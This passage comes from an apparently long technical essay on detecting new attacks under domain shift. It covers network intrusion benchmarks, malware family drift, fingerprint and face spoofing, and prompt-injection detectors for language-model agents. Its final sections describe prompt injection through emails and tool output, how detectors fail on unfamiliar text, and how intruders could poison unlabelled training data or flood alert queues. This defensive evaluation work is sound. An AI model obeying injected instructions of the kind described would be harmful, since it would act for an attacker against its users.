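- a model trained only on the labelled target records that the adaptation method also received
- a model trained on the full target training set, with all its labels

The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five classes. Chizari and colleagues convert it into GapClosure, which measures how far a method gets from the source-only score towards the score with full target labels:

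GapClosure = (F_method − F_source) / (F_full − F_source)

With CICIDS2017 as the source and only shared features, the source-only model scored 0.558 and the fully labelled model scored 0.940. Geometric Graph Alignment (GGA), an adaptation method, scored 0.877 with 10,000 labels. It closed 0.319 of the 0.382 gap between those two models, a GapClosure of 0.835.

GGA adapts from a single source, while JSTN (Joint Semantic Transfer Network) combines several sources and refines pseudo-labels for the target. With 10,000 labels, GGA closed 0.633 to 0.835 of the gap and JSTN closed 0.776 to 0.926. The table gives the GapClosure of adaptation, followed by the GapClosure of direct training on the same labelled records, which is calculated from the published differences.

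| Source | Features | 2,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | Shared | 0.778 / 0.711 | 0.835 / 0.837 | 0.857 / 0.898 |
| CICIDS2017 | Filled in | 0.642 / 0.679 | 0.707 / 0.752 | 0.727 / 0.824 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Shared | 0.651 / 0.693 | 0.722 / 0.792 | 0.745 / 0.855 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Filled in | 0.566 / 0.668 | 0.633 / 0.785 | 0.663 / 0.841 |
| CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15 | Shared | 0.718 / 0.762 | 0.776 / 0.905 | 0.827 / 0.952 |
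| CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15 | Filled in | 0.837 / 0.779 | 0.897 / 0.902 | 0.908 / 0.936 |
| CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD | Shared | 0.858 / 0.796 | 0.926 / 0.868 | 0.936 / 0.923 |
| CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD | Filled in | 0.800 / 0.813 | 0.872 / 0.941 | 0.891 / 0.958 |

Chizari and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as ties. By that standard, adaptation did better than direct training in three of the eight settings with 2,000 labels, one with 10,000 and none with 20,000. Direct training did better in four, five and seven settings, respectively. Two other adaptation methods, tested with 10,000 labels, produced the same result in seven of the eight settings.

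CORAL provides the closest comparison with unsupervised adaptation. Its scores correspond to a GapClosure of 0.22 to 0.32, while direct training on 2,000 labelled records reached 0.67 to 0.81. CORAL is a simple method, and a better one might recover more without labels, but it would have to recover more than twice as much as CORAL to match direct training.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

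Part of the advantage of direct training may come from the type of model. The reference points all use LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, while the adaptation methods are neural networks. This matters little to a company choosing between complete systems, since it can use trees too, but it makes the value of adaptation itself harder to judge. The benchmark also doesn't include trees trained on the source and labelled target records together, an obvious compromise.

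The label counts may understate how many records a team would have to label. The benchmark reserves 20,000 Edge-IIoTset records for validation and selects neural models by their validation F1. If this selection used the labels of those records, a team would have to label them too, which would add ten times the smallest label budget.

Direct training with 2,000 labels scored higher with fewer features, which is hard to explain. It scored 0.829 on the 22 features that CICIDS2017 shares with the target, but 0.857 on the 14 that UNSW-NB15 also shares. Those 14 should be a subset of the 22, and direct training uses no source records. The difference of 0.028 is larger than the 0.025 by which JSTN beat direct training in its one win with 10,000 labels.

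Whether adaptation beats labelling also depends on the target. In a smaller test on ToN-IoT with 12,000 labels, adaptation did better than labelling in both settings with shared features. With filled-in features, it did worse in one setting and tied in the other. Its GapClosure was only 0.650 to 0.680.

### What unknown classes would change

Chizari and colleagues leave open-set adaptation to future work, so their results don't show how either adaptation or labelling some target traffic handles a new attack. GGA and JSTN have no "unknown" output in this benchmark, so they would have to assign each of the building's botnet flows to one of the five classes.

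Labelling could have an extra advantage, because an analyst who recognises a botnet flow can create a class for it. If the botnet produces 2% of the traffic, 10,000 randomly chosen flows will include about 200 of its flows. An open-set method might reject the same flows without labels, but someone would still have to investigate them to learn what they were.

Direct training loses its advantage when the attack is rare. If 100 of the building's million daily flows come from the botnet, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one botnet flow, which gives direct training almost nothing to learn from. The benchmark might still fairly measure how well direct training recognises common traffic.

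### Finding one example of a rare attack

If a fraction α of flows belongs to a new attack, an analyst who labels flows at random needs about 1/α labels on average to find one example. For α = 0.01%, that is 10,000 labels. The analyst has a 37% chance of finding no examples in the first 10,000 labels, and needs about 30,000 to be 95% sure of finding one.

A novelty score lets the analyst search only the flows that the detector rejects. The expected number of labels is then one divided by the precision of those alerts:

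labels needed = (rα + βₜ(1 − α)) / rα

where r is recall on the new attack and βₜ is the false-alarm rate in the building. When the attack is rare, this is fewer than random sampling needs by a factor of about r/βₜ. The table compares random sampling with a detector that has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and with one that background shift has left with 75% recall and a 9.2% false-alarm rate.

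| Share of flows from the new attack | Random sampling | Alerts, 1% false alarms | Alerts, 9.2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 labels | 112 labels | 1,228 labels |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 12 | 124 |
| 2% | 50 | 1.5 | 7 |

Even the weaker detector reduces the work about eightfold for the rarest attack. It would be tiresome as an alarm, but it could still help in choosing what to label. A bad score does not help. Searching the alerts from the ordinary neural network that Wilkie and colleagues tested on Heartbleed would be no better than searching at random.

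The most practical use for open-set adaptation on a new network may be to rank traffic for an analyst to review. It needs to rank enough botnet flows above ordinary device traffic for the analyst to find one, even if it misses others.

### What to do with rejected records

Labelling rejected records one at a time wastes effort if thousands of them come from the same thermostat. Grouping similar records first avoids this. Suppose the 10,089 daily alerts from the better detector fall into 50 groups, and one group contains only botnet flows. An analyst who checks one flow per group, in random order, will find the botnet after about 26 labels on average. But if the botnet flows share a group with thermostat reports, the analyst may check a thermostat report and dismiss the whole group.

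Active learning methods choose which records a person should label. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on protecting intrusion detectors from manipulated inputs, lists the usual strategies. They select the records with the least certain predictions, records on which several models disagree, uncertain records in dense regions of the data, or a varied set that covers the data. The paper also cites work by Vaarandi and Guerra-Manzanares that used active learning to prioritise intrusion alerts.

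Much of the research on active learning with unknown classes aims to avoid labelling examples from those classes, whereas a security team wants to find them. Lyuo (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, filters out images that probably belong to unknown classes so that annotators can concentrate on the classes of interest. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) reports that ordinary strategies select too many unknown examples because those examples look uncertain or unusual. That tendency is useful to an analyst looking for new attacks. The same paper found that keeping the unknown classes separate during training helped a model learn the known ones, so labelling a new attack may also help a detector recognise the classes it already covers.

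Lian and Guerra-Manzanares built the whole process into their system for industrial devices, MI²DAS. It works as follows:

1. One model separates normal traffic from suspicious traffic.
2. Another divides the suspicious traffic into known attacks and a pool of unknown ones.
3. People label a small starting set of records, which joins the training data for known attacks.
4. The system then either pseudo-labels the records in the pool that it is most confident about, which is called self-training, or asks an expert to label the ones it is least sure of.
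5. The newly labelled records move from the pool into the training data, and the system retrains its classifier. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

In one experiment on Edge-IIoTset, the classifier started with 4, 7, 10 or 13 of the 14 attack types and learned the rest in one update. The table shows macro-F1 after the update, averaged over five random choices of the starting attacks.

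| Attack types known at the start | Self-training | Expert labels for uncertain records |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.830 |
| 7 | 0.865 | 0.811 |
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.830 |
| 13 | 0.897 | 0.813 |

The model's own labels worked better than an expert's, perhaps because self-training also begins with hand-labelled records and can then add many more records than a person could label. Uncertain records may also be poor examples of their class, since they tend to lie near its edges.

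In another experiment, the attacks arrived in stages, from 4 known types to all 14. Between the first and last updates, macro-F1 fell from 0.913 to 0.885 when the system kept its pseudo-labelled records for later training, and to 0.864 when it used only hand-labelled records. The pseudo-labels therefore helped more than they hurt, at least over these four updates.

These figures are probably optimistic for a live network. The update experiments started with all the new attacks in the pool, but in use the pool would also receive false alarms from the first model. Where attacks are rare, most of the pool could be harmless traffic, and self-training might then teach the updated model to label some of it as an attack. All the data came from Edge-IIoTset, so the experiments also did not test transfer to a second network.

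### Learning an attack from a few examples

After an analyst finds one botnet flow, the detector may still need more examples to learn the attack. *PANDORA* (Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed to learn new attacks from one, five or ten labelled examples.

PANDORA represents each flow as a bell-shaped distribution instead of a single point, to capture the model's uncertainty. It averages the labelled examples of each class into a prototype and assigns each new flow to the class with the nearest prototype. Training repeats this task many times with small sets of labelled flows, so the network learns a measure of similarity that it can apply to new classes.

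Awasthi and colleagues tested PANDORA on CICIDS2017 with one, two or three attack classes missing from the initial training. The table shows PANDORA's F1, then that of PTN-IDS, an earlier detector that also uses prototypes.

| Missing classes | 1 example per class | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (DDoS) | 0.914 / 0.765 | 0.967 / 0.907 | 0.981 / 0.930 |
| Two | 0.586 / 0.680 | 0.879 / 0.823 | 0.894 / 0.837 |
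| Three | 0.554 / 0.592 | 0.831 / 0.779 | 0.879 / 0.808 |

Going from one example to five made the largest difference. But when an attack is as rare as α = 0.01%, finding ten examples takes about 100,000 labels by random sampling or 1,120 with the better novelty score. The real number could be much lower, because once the analyst finds one botnet flow, they can search for similar ones.

The results on a second dataset are harder to interpret. After training on CICIDS2017, PANDORA was 56.5% accurate on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with one labelled example per class and 66.9% accurate with five, but 99.1% accurate in a "zero-shot" test with no labels from the new dataset. Labels should not make a detector that much worse. The zero-shot test may have been easier, since Awasthi and colleagues describe zero-shot detection as deciding whether traffic is benign or anomalous. The attack types in the test also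 occur in CICIDS2017, so the result is not clear evidence about unseen attacks.

The same test does support labelling. A baseline without adaptation reached 17.2% accuracy, whereas PTN-IDS reached 95.1% after fine-tuning with five examples per class.

PANDORA's novelty threshold is the 95th percentile of distances between benign validation flows and their prototypes, plus a small margin. Awasthi and colleagues argue that this controls false alarms in any environment, but background shift would change the false-alarm rate.

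### Adapting without new labels

Pasdar and colleagues tried to avoid most manual labelling with ZAID, their detector for military networks. It pseudo-labels each zone's traffic by combining the scores of a shared classifier, a local version of that classifier and an autoencoder. A central server averages the zones' updates.

The study's main result, 83.2% accuracy on ToN-IoT, gives almost no information about performance on the three attacks missing from the labelled training data. Of roughly 160,000 records in the zones, only 108 were from these attacks: 67 man-in-the-middle, 24 DDoS and 17 DoS. Misclassifying all 108 would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The published precision and recall imply that about half of the test records were attacks, which matches the zones' full traffic rather than a test on the missing attacks alone.

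The test on UNSW-NB15 has a similar problem. About 97% of the attack records in its zones are cross-site scripting, injection and password attacks, ToN-IoT classes that UNSW-NB15 lacks. The best accuracy, 71.6%, is therefore weak evidence about transfer to the attacks in the second dataset.

On ToN-IoT, adaptation also gained little over the shared classifier. The shared classifier's score alone gave 81.8% accuracy and 86.1% recall. The best combination raised accuracy by 1.4 points and produced far fewer false alarms, but recall fell to 67.9%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the operator weighs missed attacks against wasted investigations.

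### When an attacker can influence the training data

Adaptation learns from traffic on the target network, and an intruder may control some of that traffic. Tampering with training data to change what a model learns is called poisoning. Pasdar and colleagues cite research showing that both poisoning and attempts to evade detection are practical threats to intrusion detectors. Systems that share model updates are also vulnerable because a compromised zone can send a harmful update without altering anyone else's data.

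Unlabelled data are especially exposed to manipulation because nobody checks them. If the detector pseudo-labels the flows it classifies as benign and trains on them, an intruder could try to gradually shift what it classifies as benign. If the detector always flags the most unusual 1% of flows, a burst of conspicuous but harmless traffic can use up that quota and leave the botnet's traffic below the threshold.

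Manual labelling makes it harder for an intruder to plant a false label, but the intruder can still flood the pool of rejected records with harmless traffic. Adding 100,000 harmless flows to the better detector's daily alerts would raise the expected number of labels needed to find one botnet flow from 112 to about 1,220. Grouping similar records would reduce the extra labelling if the added flows resembled each other.

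Some defences limit what unverified traffic can change. PANDORA separates detection from learning, so a rejected flow doesn't immediately alter the model, and it adds a class only after several confirmed examples. For shared updates, Pasdar and colleagues list validation and robust aggregation, which limits the influence of extreme updates. They also list secure aggregation, which protects privacy by hiding each zone's update from the server, but this can make a harmful update harder to spot. ZAID itself assumes that every zone is honest.

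The company could also keep a fixed set of trusted, labelled flows and test the detector on it after every update, returning to the previous version if recall falls or false alarms rise. This would show whether the detector had got worse on the known classes, but not whether it had learned to accept the botnet, because the trusted set contains no botnet flows until an analyst finds some.

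## Do malware, biometric spoofing and prompt-attack data pose the same problem?

Detectors of malware, fake fingerprints and malicious prompts also encounter known classes that look different from the training examples and attacks that were missing from the training data. The main difference is that many of these systems can only accept or refuse an input. None of the studies below combines training on unlabelled target data with rejecting unknown classes, so each covers only part of open-set domain adaptation.

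| Data | What changes between source and target | Unseen class | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Devices, users and recording tools | A new attack type | Which alert to send, if any |
| Malware | The date of the programs | A new malware family | Malicious or benign, or which family |
| Face and fingerprint images | The camera or sensor | A new kind of mask or material | Genuine or fake |
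| Text that a language model reads | Where the text comes from and its format | A new kind of malicious instruction | Allow or block |

### Malware families that appear over time

A malware family is a group of malicious programs with similar behaviour. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) distinguishes new families, which correspond to unknown classes, from changes within known families, which correspond to background shift. The source domain usually contains programs collected before some date, and the target domain contains those collected after it.

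Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE* (2021), built an influential detector of new families. CADE trains an autoencoder on pairs of programs and minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · [(1 − y) · d² + y · max(0, m − d)²]

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of a program's features x, d is the distance between the two programs' representations, and y is 0 if the programs belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. Programs of the same class move together, while programs of different classes move apart until they are at least m from each other.

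CADE then applies a distance score. For each class, it takes the training samples' distances from the class centre and finds their median and their typical deviation from that median. A new sample's score for the class is

|distance from the centre − median distance| / typical deviation

CADE flags a sample if its score exceeds 3.5 for every class. Suppose a family has a median distance of 2 and a typical deviation of 0.4. A program 4 from the centre scores 5 and looks new. In a family with the same median but a typical deviation of 0.8, it would score 2.5 and count as known. Because the rule uses medians, one odd training sample can't widen a class as it can in OSDN. Taken literally, though, the formula would also flag a program at the exact centre of the first family, since its score is 5 too. CADE ranks flagged samples by distance from the nearest centre, so an analyst would see this one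 last.

Yang and colleagues withheld each of eight Android malware families in turn and trained on the older programs from the other seven. Their drift detector, CADE, had an average F1 of 0.96 for detecting the withheld family, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, an earlier drift detector, and 0.72 for an ordinary autoencoder. CADE also scored 0.96 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 traffic with one of three attacks withheld. These scores apply when an analyst checks samples in ranked order and stops after about as many as the withheld class contained. If the researchers used labels to choose the stopping point, the scores are a best case.

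A larger test used 20,613 Windows malware samples from a security company. With ten known families, CADE detected 153 of 160 new ones, with an F1 of 0.95. With 15 known families, F1 fell to 0.87, mainly because some new variants of known families lay further from the old centres than the new families did, which is similar to the thermostat problem. Neither malware test included benign programs, so the results don't show how often CADE would flag a new but harmless app. CADE trains without target data, so it does open-set recognition.

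CADE also helped choose which samples to label. A classifier trained on one Android collection had an F1 of 0.70 on a slightly newer one. Adding labels for 150 samples selected by CADE raised this to 0.92, while 150 selected by Transcend raised it to 0.76. The published comparison doesn't include a random selection, so it doesn't show how much CADE improves on labelling samples at random.

### What recent malware studies found

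CADE did much worse on data covering a longer period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) built *LAMDA*, a dataset of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 that includes 1,380 malware families. CADE missed 47.3% of positive cases on LAMDA and had a false-alarm rate of 17.3%, compared with 11.9% and 1.0% on an older dataset that ends in 2018.

Ordinary detectors failed in a more one-sided way, missing much of the later malware but rarely flagging benign apps. Haque and colleagues trained LightGBM to separate malicious apps from benign ones using data from 2013 and 2014. It missed 1.7% of malware from months of those years held out of training, 50.5% from 2016 and 2017, and 64.1% from 2018 onwards. Its false-alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3% over the same periods. The 64.1% figure is imprecise because it averages over years and 2025 has only 23 malware samples.

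*EMBER2024* (2025) tests new families more directly, using a LightGBM detector and a test set that includes 2,709 files from 75 families absent from training. On those files combined with 303,000 benign ones, the detector's AUPRC was 0.899, compared with 0.997 on the whole test set. New families may well be harder to detect, as the paper concludes, but malware also made up only 0.9% of the files in this test, which lowers AUPRC by itself. For example, the detector caught 94.5% of all malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. With those error rates, 99% of its alerts would be correct if half the files were malicious, but only 46% if 0.9% were.

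Detectors that do have to reject new families can still fail almost completely. *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD* (2026) tests a detector that represents each program as a graph of its function calls. The researchers held out five families in turn and set the rejection threshold on validation data, and the detector accepted 95.5% of samples from the held-out families as known. *AndroTruth* (2025) found a similar problem in Android malware from later dates, where one classifier tended to assign new families to a small set of known ones.

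None of these detectors trained on unlabelled target data. Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, did use such data, in monthly collections of Windows malware from 2024. In each month after the first, 27% to 50% of the families had been absent the month before. Their method has three steps:

1. It turns programs into images, aligns the old labelled images with the new unlabelled ones, and assigns pseudo-labels to the new ones.
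2. It keeps a pseudo-label only if the model is at least 95% confident and the program is not an outlier within its predicted class.
3. It trains a second classifier on the old labels and the remaining pseudo-labels, and tests it on the following month.

The best version of the second step kept 61% of the new programs and raised the accuracy of their pseudo-labels from 79.8% to 88.2%. The full method improved accuracy by up to 12.6% over no adaptation and came within 4% of the accuracy reached by training with all the target labels. It also matched an earlier adaptation method that used 300 labelled target samples.

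This method adapts to new malware families but has no "unknown" output. Li and Bertino explicitly assume the same labels in both domains, which works because a new family is still malware. The second step discards unusual programs instead of reporting them, so the model may learn least from the newest families. The benign programs had no dates, and the researchers assumed that benign software stays fairly stable. The experiment therefore tests changing malware against largely unchanging benign software, which is easier than moving a detector to a building full of new devices.

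*Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (2024) describes family classification as either closed-set or open-set domain adaptation and tests both settings. But its method uses a few labelled samples from the target domain, so an analyst must already have identified some of the new programs.

### Fake faces and fingerprints

A spoof detector distinguishes a real person from an imitation, such as a mask or an artificial fingertip, using data from a camera or other sensor. A new sensor changes the images of both real and fake fingers, and a fake made from a new material is equivalent to a new attack.

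*A Survey on Unknown Presentation Attack Detection for Fingerprint* (2020) found that most work on new spoofing materials kept the sensor the same, and that only a few methods dealt with new materials and a new sensor together. *An Open Patch Generator based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2023) still reports results for the easier case, with average errors of 5.0% and 7.1% on two datasets in which every test material was new but the sensor was familiar. On another dataset, where only a third of the fake fingerprints used new materials, the average error was 5.9%.

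*Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) lists a method that caught 87.9% of fakes while wrongly rejecting 0.2% of real fingers when both the sensor and the materials used to make the fakes were new. The method uses a few images from the new sensor to make its training images look as though that sensor had captured them, but it has no examples of the new materials. The paper also notes that new materials alone can raise a detector's error rate up to threefold.

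Face researchers have run similar tests using domain generalisation, which means training without any target images. *Learning Facial Liveness Representation for Domain Generalized Face Anti-spoofing* (2022) trained on several datasets and tested on another whose 3D masks appeared in none of them. The method beat earlier ones in all four tests. *Domain-Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing with Unknown Attacks* (2023) generates artificial examples of unknown attacks, much as OSDN does, and uses them as attack samples, so the detector learns to reject them without a separate "unknown" class.

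When a fingerprint test changes both the sensor and the spoof material, the cause of an error is unclear, as with pairs of intrusion datasets. *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Based on Local Features Encoding for Unknown Attacks* (2019) addresses this by using separate tests for a new material on a known sensor and for a new sensor.

### Malicious instructions to language models

Language models often read emails, web pages and the output of other software on a user's behalf. In prompt injection, an attacker who controls some of that text inserts instructions for the model. Developers screen the text with a detector, and each source acts as a domain with its own format and vocabulary.

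*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much detectors depend on having trained on data from the same source. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 benign and malicious prompts, and trained simple classifiers on the activations of four language models reading those prompts. The table compares AUROC on random splits with AUROC when one whole dataset is left out at a time.

| Language model | Random splits | Whole dataset left out |
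|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance of ranking a benign prompt as more suspicious than a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. This is partly because 11 of the datasets contain only benign or only malicious prompts, so a classifier can do well on random splits by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify the dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy.

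New benign text caused false alarms, as new benign devices do on a network. The Llama classifier flagged 0.8% of emails from the Enron company when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when the whole Enron dataset was left out of training.

Fomin also tried to remove the differences between datasets with seven standard methods, including DANN. They changed overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Removing the directions in the representation that best identified the dataset caused the largest loss, although it improved accuracy on one held-out dataset by 21.4 points while lowering it on another by 34.4. This suggests that some of the information that identifies datasets also identifies attacks. Alignment again conflicts with detection, though Fomin aligned several training sources and never used the target. A held-out dataset can also contain familiar attacks,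 so the results combine domain shift with an unknown amount of novelty.

### A familiar attack in unfamiliar text

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) came closer to separating shift from novelty. Liu tested 15 released detectors on BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code answers, and on tool output from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated workplaces for AI agents. The middle columns show the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. The last column shows how many harmless AgentDojo tasks each detector would interrupt at its default threshold.

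| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, which explains its lead on that benchmark. The data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the cases with the other nine, so training on an attack gave it no advantage once the surrounding text had changed. Nine attacks are a small sample, but the result suggests that domain shift affected this detector more than the novelty of the attacks did.

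A detector that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too, but its rank at catching attacks was a poor predictor of its rank elsewhere. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise found that no type of model was best on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

All of these evaluations measure how existing detectors transfer. None trains a detector on unlabelled text from the target, although an agent's developers could easily record such text.

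### When the only choice is to allow or block

An "unknown" label is most useful when someone can investigate. A malware analyst can study an unfamiliar family, and a network analyst can inspect a suspicious camera, but a door lock or an AI agent usually has to act at once. In the deployments Liu considers, the system either drops flagged text or stops to ask a person, and Liu counts the user's task as blocked in both cases. Labelling text "unknown" there would have the same effect as labelling it an attack.

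Such a system has to decide which way to treat unfamiliar cases. If a missed attack costs M, a wrongly blocked case costs F, and a share p of unfamiliar cases are attacks, blocking them is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing an attack does 50 times as much harm as blocking a benign flow, blocking a flagged flow is justified only when the probability p that it is an attack exceeds about 2%. In the earlier example with 100 botnet flows among a million, only 0.9% of the alerts were real, so blocking every flagged flow would do more harm than allowing them all. A fingerprint reader can be stricter, since a wrongly rejected user can often try again.

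A system could instead send uncertain cases for a slower check, but this only works if the detector is uncertain about new attacks. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors to give 1% false alarms on one dataset, then kept those thresholds for other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the test, and rated the missed attacks on average at most 1% likely to be malicious. These low scores may partly result from the thresholds, because if a threshold is close to zero, every missed attack must score close to zero. Either way, a check limited to scores near 50% would catch few of the missed attacks.

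Matching features across datasets is less of a problem outside network traffic, because the same software can process programs, images or text from any source. Format can still mislead a detector. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's output, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it caught about the same share of attacks. Class labels can also be as disputed as they are in intrusion data. Yang and colleagues left out the Android malware family Opfake because some antivirus programs labeled samples as Opfake that others labeled as FakeInstaller.

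Clean benign data are also easier to obtain in some of these fields than on a live network. A company can ask its own staff to try a new fingerprint sensor, and Liu got harmless tool output by replaying each task's correct steps with no attack present. Adding such data to the source would help with support overlap.
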